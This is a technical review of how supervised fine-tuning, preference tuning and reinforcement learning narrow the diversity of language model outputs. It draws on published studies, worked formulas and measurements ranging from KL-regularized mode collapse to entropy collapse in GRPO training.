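GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, with common settings, the objective's optimum often has a single peak by construction, so better training would only bring the model closer to it. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the optimum favours the better one by a factor of more than 10⁴³.

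When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely after tuning. In one of the paper's examples, the reference model gives one good answer 1.7% of the time and another 0.26% of the time, and their rewards are 0.75 and 1.0. At β = 0.15, the first answer is still slightly more likely at the optimum. At β = 0.1, the second is more likely by about 1.8 to 1, and at β = 0.01 by roughly ten billion to one. The two are equally likely only when β is about 0.13, and this value would be different for another pair of answers.

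When all correct answers earn the same reward, as is common when a program marks answers right or wrong, the exponential factor is the same for each of them. A correct answer that starts out 15 times rarer than another therefore stays 15 times rarer, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the standard runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

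This is a stronger collapse than the formula requires, since equal rewards should preserve the original ratio. Unless the base model already produced almost only 1s, the training process must have added to the collapse. Chance may explain it, because an answer that comes up more often in early samples gets more reinforcement and then comes up even more often. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* states the general claim more cautiously, saying that such settings tend to concentrate the target's probability.

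*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the reference model. The tuned model reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1 and the reference model favors neither answer. Suppose 80% of raters prefer y, but the reference model gives y′ nine times as often as y. At β = 1, the tuned model chooses y only 31% of the time, even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly.

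If the reference model gives an answer almost no probability, the tuned model does too, however many raters like that answer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse. They drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and a smaller model and found that the reference model often favoured one answer in a pair almost completely. Differences in length may be part of the reason, because longer texts tend to have much lower probabilities.

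Xiao and colleagues removed the reference model by replacing the KL penalty with a pure entropy term. In theory this matches the raters' preferences exactly, but OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, produced unnatural text with a perplexity of over 2,300, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is in effect choosing between at each step. There are vastly more meaningless strings of tokens than meaningful ones, and a reward model trained on ordinary answers may not score all the meaningless ones low. Xiao and colleagues also show that switching to any of a broad family of other measures of distance from the reference model doesn't solve the problem, and GX-Chen and colleagues show the same for the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction.

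### Causes outside the objective

Raters may also prefer text that feels familiar. The paper that introduced Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method, calls this typicality bias. Its effect follows from the formula for the optimum. Suppose the reward includes a bonus for familiarity of c × log π_ref(y), where c is the strength of the bias. For answers of equal quality, the optimum is then proportional to

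π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β).

If c and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and an answer that was ten times as likely as another becomes a hundred times as likely. If β is 0.01 and c is unchanged, the exponent is 11. Preference tuning would then narrow the output even where no answer is better than any other.

Raters' tastes in formatting can have a similar effect on style. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models were all strongly biased towards features such as lists, bold text and emojis. This shows that rewards can favour one style for reasons unrelated to content. It isn't evidence of typicality bias, since a heavily formatted answer need not be a familiar one.

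DPO adds a problem of its own, which comes from how it treats rejected answers. For each pair, with chosen answer w and rejected answer l, it computes a margin

m = β × [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))]

and minimises the loss −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) set out how this loss follows from the RLHF objective in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*. Differentiating it gives

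gradient = −β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l)].

Each training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor σ(−m) starts at one half and shrinks as the margin m grows.

The loss depends only on the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, so it can fall even if the chosen answer becomes less likely. If both start at 10% and training takes the chosen answer to 8% and the rejected one to 0.1%, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.50 at β = 0.1. The 11.9 percentage points of probability that the pair loses go to other answers, and this comparison does not determine which ones.

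A rejected answer may also be good. If the data include verdicts from ten raters, six preferring w and four preferring l, the loss is lowest at a finite margin, which corresponds to the 98/2 split calculated earlier. If the data include only one rater's verdict, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so DPO keeps lowering the rejected answer's probability until training stops or similar pairs with the opposite verdict counteract this.

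The way developers choose preference pairs also affects diversity. Lanchantin and colleagues note that developers commonly pair the highest-reward answer with the lowest-reward one, which leaves out other good answers. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for random character descriptions, it named more than 10% of the characters Astrid. DPO training made the descriptions less diverse, especially when the pairs came from the model as it trained instead of from a fixed set. A model that trains on its own current answers has less variety to learn from as those answers become more alike.

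Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's range of answers before preference tuning begins. If the data contain one example answer per prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer with certainty. More varied examples would teach it to spread probability over more answers. Because the fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference model, its narrowness carries over to the optimum of preference tuning.

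Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on questions about cultural values, using only answers from one side, such as the individualist one. Well before finishing one pass through the data, the models chose that side on nearly all held-out questions. With more training, they also became worse at arguing or choosing the other side when told to. In Llama-3.1 this ability fell to near zero but was not erased, since a little extra training on recognising which answer fitted which view restored it to over 90%. The model still mostly kept its new default.

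Chat templates, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, can also reduce diversity. Fine-tuned models give more similar answers to open-ended prompts with a full template than with minimal formatting, even at high temperatures. One possible explanation is that the model learned to give a narrower range of answers in this format, so the markers trigger that behavior.

### How far the argument carries over to real training

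The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and developers stop well before that. Xiao and colleagues say that early stopping reduces the bias but can't remove it, because the target stays the same. Trained models can still differ greatly from the end point. When Slocum and colleagues drew 128 solutions per maths problem from a 7-billion-parameter model tuned with DPO at β = 0.1, 30% to 40% of them repeated earlier ones. Those samples were wasted, but the model was still far from giving one answer every time.

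The direction of the effect matches the theory. Dierking and colleagues ran DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1, and the favoured side became more dominant with more training steps and a weaker KL penalty. But the preferences in their main runs were unanimous, so these runs show that harder training narrows a model's outputs further, but not that it turns a slim majority into near-certainty.

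Whether sharpening is harmful depends on why raters disagree. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, two raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they note that much of this is probably random error. Suppose one answer is truly better, but each rater picks the wrong one a quarter of the time. Two raters would then disagree on 37.5% of comparisons. A model that copied their 75/25 split would give the worse answer a quarter of the time, while the optimum at β = 0.1 gives it about once in 59,000 answers. In this case, sharpening has a similar effect to taking a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues suggest this as one reason their method worked best when it added a moderate amount of entropy, but not enough to fully match the raters' split.

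The formula doesn't distinguish such errors from real differences in taste, or from cases where both answers are fine. Slocum and colleagues suggest that a tuned model will use one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if people have no strong preference between them. Under their formula, that depends on how close the preference is to a tie. An exact tie leaves the reference model's ratio unchanged, and a 51/49 split at β = 0.1 becomes only 60/40. But learned reward models make mistakes, and if one scores a synonym 0.3 too high, the optimum at β = 0.1 favours that word by 20 to 1.

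A larger β would reduce all these effects, but it would also make bad answers more likely. If 95% of raters reject an answer and the reference model is neutral, the model still gives it 5% of the time at β = 1, and practically never at β = 0.1. Lanchantin and colleagues add that a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model, which fits human preferences less well. In small simulations, GX-Chen and colleagues found that a larger β spread probability over more of the good answers, but also over more of the poor ones.

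A narrower model isn't necessarily worse for the average user. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* examines how much average usefulness RLHF loses when users have different preferences. It concludes that the most severe losses in earlier theory come from a mismatch between the reference model and the source of the answers that raters compared, rather than from RLHF itself.

Lower entropy can improve performance. Omura and colleagues separated the two parts of the KL penalty, as Slocum and colleagues did, but reduced the weight on entropy. With that weight cut by 10%, a model based on Mistral-7B scored 28.8% on grade-school maths, compared with 26.4% for standard DPO, and improved slightly on three other benchmarks. The maths gain is uncertain because the scores had error margins of around two points. Omura and colleagues also report better pass@k on maths problems, although the geometry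 example suggests that lower entropy would reduce it. Users can still raise the sampling temperature, so a model trained to have lower entropy doesn't have to give less varied answers in use.

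## How much variety post-training removes, and how much of the loss is errors

The formulas for preference tuning predict that variety will fall, but developers stop training well before the optimum, so only measurements can show how far it falls in practice. A fall in variety does no harm if it only removes errors, as when a model that used to give ten different wrong answers to a question now gives the right one every time.

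### Early comparisons

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF in 7-billion-parameter models that summarised text. RLHF made summaries of the same text more alike, both in wording and by embedding measures. It also made summaries of different texts more alike.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, found that alignment also reduces conceptual diversity, for example in the colours models associate with words. "Alignment" in this literature usually means post-training that makes a model helpful and safe.

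West and Potts (2025) looked for tasks on which the narrowing makes a model perform worse in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. Base models did better at generating random numbers, at creative writing, and at games such as rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek. Aligned models favoured the number 7, became almost fully predictable in some game positions, and produced writing that was pleasant but less original.

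In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks rock 90% of the time loses 90% of rounds to an opponent who always plays paper, while a player who picks each move with equal probability can't be exploited. Such games are an exception to the rule that a model with one attempt should always give its best answer, because any move becomes a bad one once the opponent expects it.

West and Potts also found that models with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks. They interpret this as a trade-off between the two kinds of ability. The correlation might also arise because the higher-scoring models had more post-training.

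*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures narrowing at the level of tokens. Its branching factor is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

branching factor = exp(entropy of the whole answer / number of tokens).

Small differences in the branching factor compound over a long answer. A 100-token answer has about 10³⁰ plausible versions with a branching factor of 2, but about 80 million with a factor of 1.2.

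The study compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, with up to 70 billion parameters, on exam questions, news, stories and text with set constraints. According to a chapter on the same work in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), alignment sharply concentrates probability near the start of an answer. When a model writes out its reasoning, the concentration extends to later positions and the output becomes less sensitive to sampling settings. Narrowing at the start could matter most for problem solving, because the opening lines of a solution often determine its method.

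*Artificial Hivemind* added evidence that different models give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same queries and found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 for the 25 models in the paper's main results. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth. A score near 0.71 is unremarkable, since answers to the same prompt are often that similar even when their ideas differ.

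Jiang and colleagues also pooled 1,250 answers to each query, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from one model if each model had its own distinctive kind of answer, and from about 22 if the answers didn't depend on which model wrote them. Nobody has measured the equivalent number for 25 independent human writers.

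Because Jiang and colleagues compared finished models with one another, their results can't show how much variety each model lost during post-training.

### One model family, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed before-and-after comparison. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, mathematics, stories and contested social questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

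The versions belong to three branches: Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer; Instruct models, which answer directly; and RL-Zero models, which skip both SFT and preference tuning. The table shows how mean embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value and averaged over all tasks.

| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
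|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score, whose maximum for 16 answers is 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it ended at 1.3.

Most of Think's loss of variety came before preference tuning, so amplifying raters' preferences can't have caused it directly. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the SFT data, in which just two models wrote all the worked solutions.

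Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity. A second round of SFT, on data from more sources, reduced the loss to 38%, but DPO then removed much of the regained diversity. On this evidence, SFT can widen a model's outputs as well as narrow them.

The comparison can't show that the number of teachers made the difference, because the Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added other kinds of tasks, and Instruct went through one more round of training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines the collapse, but their comparison shows only that the two vary together.

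The averages also combine tasks with very different losses. Think lost 78% of its diversity on contested questions, while both Think and Instruct lost about 63% on stories. However, a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity on stories, but the judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time.

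RL-Zero shows a similar pattern on GSM8K, scoring 50% to 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. So its high diversity is partly a sign that training changed it less.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the uniformity. They made the Think models skip their reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. Accuracy dropped by 8 to 32 points on the tasks with checkable answers, but the answers became hardly any more varied.

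All these percentages depend on the sampling settings. The developers of Olmo 3 recommend a temperature of 1.0 for the base model, but Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every version to keep the settings the same. The lower temperature may have narrowed some versions' outputs more than others.

### Separating errors from real narrowing

Six of the tasks have answers that a program can check. For these, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the mean embedding distance twice, once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones only.

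Suppose post-training lowers the distance from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers and from 0.20 to 0.08 among the correct ones. The falls are 0.20 and 0.12, so by this method 60% of the loss is real narrowing and 40% comes from removing errors.

| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with strict format rules) | 83% |
| Three sets of maths problems | 57–64% |
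| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming functions) | under 10% |

The share of lost variety that consists of errors differs so much between tasks that no single figure describes post-training as a whole. On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety was errors. On IFEval, the model came to use far fewer of the many valid ways to meet the same requirements.

The maths figure doesn't measure a loss of problem-solving strategies, because the measurements leave out the Think models' reasoning. A model could try several methods in its reasoning but present every solution in the same format, or use the same method every time but vary the presentation.

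The HumanEval figure could understate the narrowing, because an embedding may not capture differences in how programs work. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs by splitting each one into its syntactic parts and counting how many parts two programs share. By this measure, Think's programs were much more alike than those of the base and RL-Zero models. The distances they quote in the text, 0.53 for Think and 0.89 for the others, seem to come from different benchmarks, so the size of the gap is unclear.

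Two other features of the design could affect the split. A problem counts only if a model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts, and a weaker model may do so mainly on easy problems, where there are fewer ways to go wrong. Four of the six tasks also overlap noticeably with the post-training data, and a model that has memorised a solution will tend to repeat it. Karouzos and colleagues say that the tasks without much overlap show consistent patterns.

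### Does the narrowing weaken voting?

Majority voting is a natural way to test whether lost variety matters. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, the RL-Zero models' by 22 to 26, and Think's by only 0.4. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that Think's near-identical answers provide no independent signal.

Think had little room to improve through voting, because it already answered 93% of the questions correctly on a single attempt and could gain at most 7 points. The base model started at 56% and could gain up to 44. Voting gave the base model 55% of its possible improvement and gave Think 6%. But the questions Think gets wrong are probably the hardest in the set, and voting can't help if the right answer is rarely the most common one. Even after voting, the base model reached only about 80%, well below Think's score on a single attempt.

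Models of equal accuracy have the same room to improve, which makes their gains from voting easier to compare. On a set of algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on maths both scored about 49% on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

This is better evidence for the capability argument, though diversity among correct solutions can't be the mechanism. All correct solutions to a problem end in the same final answer, so they count as votes for that answer however much their wording differs. The gain from voting depends on how scattered the wrong answers are and how evenly success is spread across the problems.

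Diversity among correct answers may still indicate that a model hasn't settled on one fixed response per problem, which is what makes voting useful.

The matched comparison has another weakness. Removing the reasoning puts the Think model in a situation it wasn't trained for, which could make its errors unusual.

The other results are mixed. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct on single attempts (87.7% to 81.2%), but Instruct solved more at least once in 16 attempts (98.2% to 95.7%). The capability argument predicts this kind of reversal. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap at 16 attempts is about four problems, and Instruct was no more diverse than Think on average. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

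### The case that little of value is lost

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that most of the apparent loss of variety comes from better quality and from longer answers that combine several views. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice.

The chat model's answers to the same question shared more words than the base model's. On the controversial questions, the word overlap between two answers was 0.36 for the chat model and 0.17 for the base model. But the chat model's answers were also 11 times longer, and GPT-4 rated them more helpful. Their average rating was 4.8 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for the base model's.

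To check whether the chat model had dropped anything useful, Lake and colleagues sampled five base-model answers for each chat answer. GPT-4 rated how much of each base answer the chat answer covered, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers containing material the chat answer left out tended to be unhelpful. One such answer was a block of data code that had nothing to do with answering the question.

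They also sorted the answers to the controversial questions by the side each answer took. Most base-model answers said either yes or no, so repeated sampling produced both views. The chat model consistently gave answers that mostly presented both sides. In the terms of the pluralism roadmap, the chat model was less distributionally pluralistic and more Overton pluralistic than the base model.

This is a good reply to the worry that chat models hide information from readers, but a weaker reply to the capability argument. One long answer may give a reader five ideas, but if every new answer contains the same five, sampling again adds nothing. The test also included no coding and no hard problems that might need an unusual approach. GPT-4, itself a post-trained model, judged what counted as useful, although Lake and colleagues checked a small sample of its ratings and generally agreed.

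Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, go further and find that preference tuning can increase useful variety. Their main measure, effective semantic diversity, is a form of quality-adjusted diversity.

The study measured the validity and diversity of programs by running them. Each of its 108 open-ended prompts specified an input, such as lists of four numbers, and left the model free to decide what the function should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs counted as different if they gave different outputs on at least one test. For creative writing, a language model judged both quality and similarity.

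Shypula and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Preference-tuned models had more effective diversity than base models or models with SFT alone, in both programming and writing. However, the valid programs from preference-tuned models were more repetitive than those from SFT models. The preference-tuned models still had more effective diversity because many more of their programs worked.

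The published formula for comparing pairs of programs counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote the same working program 16 times and 16 broken ones would score 0.52 out of 1 for diversity. This could distort some of the programming results, but the formula for creative writing doesn't have this flaw, and the writing results are in the same direction.

### Why the measures give different verdicts

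These studies disagree largely because they count different things. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each make 16 attempts at a problem. The base model gets 6 right, using 4 methods, and makes 10 different mistakes. The tuned model gets 15 right, using 5 methods, and makes 1 mistake.

| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Different outputs of any kind | 14 | 6 |
| Different methods per correct answer | 0.67 | 0.33 |
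| Different correct methods in 16 attempts | 4 | 5 |

The base model looks more varied by the first two measures and less varied by the third. Most early studies used something like the first measure. The second resembles Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of correct answers, and the third resembles Shypula and colleagues' main measure.

The choice of diversity metric can reverse a result on the same data. In the programming experiment, models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 2.5 standard deviations higher than SFT models on effective semantic diversity, but about 2.3 standard deviations lower on embedding distance, which ignores whether the programs work.

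The third row matters most to someone who wants many usable ideas from a small number of samples, and preference tuning may well help them. The second row becomes more important as the number of samples grows. If the tuned model can produce only those five methods and the base model can produce a dozen, the base model will have produced more methods after enough attempts. Shypula and colleagues drew 32 samples per prompt, and they say researchers should test whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others.

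None of the three rows determines pass@k. Counting the methods a model uses on problems it already solves gives only indirect evidence of whether a rare method would solve other problems.

How much of the lost variety counts as errors also depends on the quality threshold. Running without errors is a low standard for a program, and a base model may miss it just because it wrote something other than a program. On a hard problem, only a correct solution counts, and post-training may make a model more reliable on familiar problems without adding any new solutions to the hard ones.

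### How much comes from the base model

All these comparisons treat the base model as the varied starting point. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that the preferred answers already exist in the base model and that post-training exposes and strengthens them.

They first sampled 50 answers to each of the 100 open-ended queries from *Artificial Hivemind*, using versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 from successive stages of post-training. After SFT, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most queries. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. This agrees with the large loss Karouzos and colleagues found at the SFT stage and extends the finding to models with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

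Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors were about the five topics in the test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still developed a favourite comparison for four of the five, and it can't have copied them from the new data.

In further runs, the fine-tuning data included one metaphor for each test topic. The comparison in that metaphor appeared in 48% to 92% of outputs when it was the one the model already favoured, but in 1% to 12% when it was the model's sixth most frequent. Adding one example of an odd comparison from outside the model's usual range, such as time as a sandwich, had no lasting effect, and the model went on writing that time is a river. Five to seven copies of the odd example were enough for the model to learn it, so fine-tuning can introduce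 a new favourite if the data repeat it.

The last experiment used no fine-tuning. Given only the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the base model produced varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. Adding a cheerful assistant's opening, "Sure! Happy to help", made its answers much more uniform. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

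In 2024, Lake and colleagues gave a base model a few example answers and some hints about content. Its answers were then as similar to a chat model's answers as the chat model's answers were to one another.

One way to understand these results is that a base model has learned from many kinds of text and is uncertain which kind it is continuing. Its total variety has two sources:

entropy of the answer = average entropy within each kind of text + information that the kind of text gives about the answer.

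Suppose the prompt is equally likely to come from a poem, a sermon, a textbook or a blog, and each kind of text always uses a different metaphor. The base model then has four equally likely answers. Once the prompt or the training makes clear that the text is a helpful assistant's reply, the only answer left is the metaphor such replies use most.

If this is right, post-training reduces the variety a user gets from repeated sampling, even though it creates few new preferences. It would also explain why a base model can look varied on some prompts and repetitive on others.

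Models' favourite answers may come from human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus. A model that repeats it could be reproducing a common human choice, and without human answers to the same prompts, we can't tell how much the model exaggerates that preference.

Fortier and colleagues suggest that more diverse fine-tuning data may not solve the problem. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing fine-tuning data from more sources, and the partial recovery of Instruct supports them. Fortier and colleagues changed a few examples in a small dataset and tested one kind of creative task, while Karouzos and colleagues observed the effect of millions of examples that differed in several ways at once. Neither study varied the breadth of a large dataset while keeping everything else the same.

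### When a model can no longer switch

A narrow default would matter less if users could get other outputs by asking. A model that always starts with classical geometry can still solve a problem with coordinates if it follows an instruction to use them.

Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's ability to take the opposite side on request, as Dierking and colleagues found in their experiments on cultural values. To find out why, they asked the models which of two answers expressed a given view. On most of the questions where a model failed to follow an instruction, it also failed to identify the matching answer. Only a small share of the failures looked like refusals, in which the model identified the answer but didn't give it.

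The results also depended on the task format. Some versions that no longer picked the other side's option in multiple-choice questions could still argue for that side in free-form answers, although further training weakened this ability too. A test that uses only one format could therefore miss part of what a model can still do.

Dierking and colleagues' results give a reason to test what a model can produce on request as well as what it produces by default. But their training data about values was deliberately one-sided, whereas developers of deployed models combine many goals in training, so the results don't show that ordinary post-training makes a model forget how to use a second method in mathematics.

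### From 7 billion parameters to frontier models

The Olmo results show that post-training can remove most of a model's semantic diversity, and that the timing and kind of loss depend on the data and the task. The percentages come from one family of small models, so they can't be assumed to hold for frontier systems.

Larger models show some of the same patterns. Fortier and colleagues found the strong similarity after SFT at 70 billion parameters. Shypula and colleagues found that models of that size had somewhat higher effective semantic diversity than smaller ones, mainly because more of their outputs were good. Schaeffer and colleagues studied metaphors written by 15 closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and measured an average similarity of 0.805 among one model's answers to the same prompt. This is close to what Jiang and colleagues reported, so repetition persists in more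 recent systems, at least on that task.

The split between errors and real narrowing is harder to extrapolate, so a result from grade-school maths may not hold for research problems. A stronger base model makes fewer mistakes on a given benchmark, so post-training has fewer errors to remove, and real narrowing could make up a larger share of any remaining loss of variety. But on problems at the edge of its ability, the same model may still make many varied mistakes, and removing them could account for most of the loss.

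The direct test is to draw the same number of samples from the base model and from the version after each stage of training, then measure variety separately among all answers and among correct ones. The developers of closed frontier models could run this test, but outside researchers can't because they don't have access to all of these versions.

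## Exploration: why reinforcement learning needs varied attempts

A narrow range of outputs can also limit what a model learns during training, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to rely on an approach only if the model sometimes tries it.

### One training step

Most research on this problem uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or one of its variants. For each prompt, a training step works like this:

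1. The model writes a group of G answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

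If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is +2.65, so a right answer counts for more when it is rarer.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory, but the model then learns only from differences within the group. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is why GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods.

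If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### The chance of a mixed group

If each answer is right with probability p, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Chance of success per answer | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
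| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

Larger groups make the model more likely to learn something from a particular hard prompt, but they don't produce more mixed groups for the same number of samples. At p = 1%, 64 answers to one prompt give a 47% chance of a mixed group, while eight answers to each of eight such prompts give 0.62 mixed groups on average.

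As with pass@k, variety helps here only by raising p. The earlier model solves a geometry problem 2% of the time, because it tries classical constructions in only 5% of its attempts and they work 40% of the time. A group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of including a success, and training on that success would make the model try constructions more often. If training on other problems had already cut constructions to 0.5% of attempts, the chance would be only 3%. Groups with no successes wouldn't correct this, because they don't make the model use the failing method less.

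*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that as training went on, the model answered more and more prompts correctly on every attempt. Its remedy, dynamic sampling, discards prompts whose attempts are all correct or all wrong, and draws new prompts until every one in the batch has both correct and wrong attempts. Adding dynamic sampling to the paper's other changes raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, from 42% to 50%.

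*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling with a fixed group size discards most of the hard prompts, so the model trains mainly on prompts of medium difficulty. Its method adapts the number of samples to each prompt. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead gives extra weight to the rare correct answers that dynamic sampling finds on hard prompts.

### Entropy collapse

Researchers usually track variety during training with policy entropy, the average entropy of the model's next-token choices. Yu and colleagues saw it fall quickly in their first runs, and the answers in some groups became nearly identical. They had also dropped the KL penalty, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. That removed one incentive to keep the answers varied.

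*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this fall in entropy, known as entropy collapse, in 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and trained on maths and programming problems with no KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90%.

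They found that a simple formula fits the relationship closely:

R = −a × exp(H) + b.

Here R is the model's score on test problems, H is its policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. Since exp(H) is essentially the branching factor, the formula implies that performance rises linearly as the number of plausible next tokens falls towards one.

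The formula also implies a maximum score of b − a, which the model reaches when entropy falls to zero and exp(H) is 1. Further training can't improve the score after that. With made-up values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, a model scores 34% at an entropy of 0.6, 48% at 0.1, and at most 50%.

Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted scores over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, so the curve's constants seem to depend on the model and its data.

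This does not prove that the model improves by using up entropy. Two quantities that both change quickly at first and then level off can fit such a curve without one causing the other, and a model that learns to solve problems will naturally become surer of its next word. Cui and colleagues say the relationship may not be universal, since studies with other models or with training data from other sources found different patterns. They also attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning, so on their account, keeping entropy up should allow further progress.

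### What causes the collapse at the level of tokens

Suppose a model chooses between two next tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.33 nats. If training rewards the common token and the split becomes 95/5, entropy falls to 0.20. If training instead rewards the rare token and the split becomes 80/20, entropy rises to 0.50.

Cui and colleagues turn this into a formula for one training step:

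change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π(a), π(a) × A(a)),

where η is the learning rate, π(a) is the probability of token a and A(a) is its advantage. The covariance is positive when the tokens the model already favours also tend to earn the higher advantages. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed positive throughout, and it was larger on easier prompts. Entropy therefore falls partly because the model is already fairly good: its most confident answers tend to be right, and training makes it more confident in them.

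Punishing wrong answers also changes entropy. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, sort the updates into four cases:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In a right answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

In the formula, a token counts as likely if its probability is above exp(−H), where H is the entropy at that point in the text. In the 90/10 example, the threshold is 72%.

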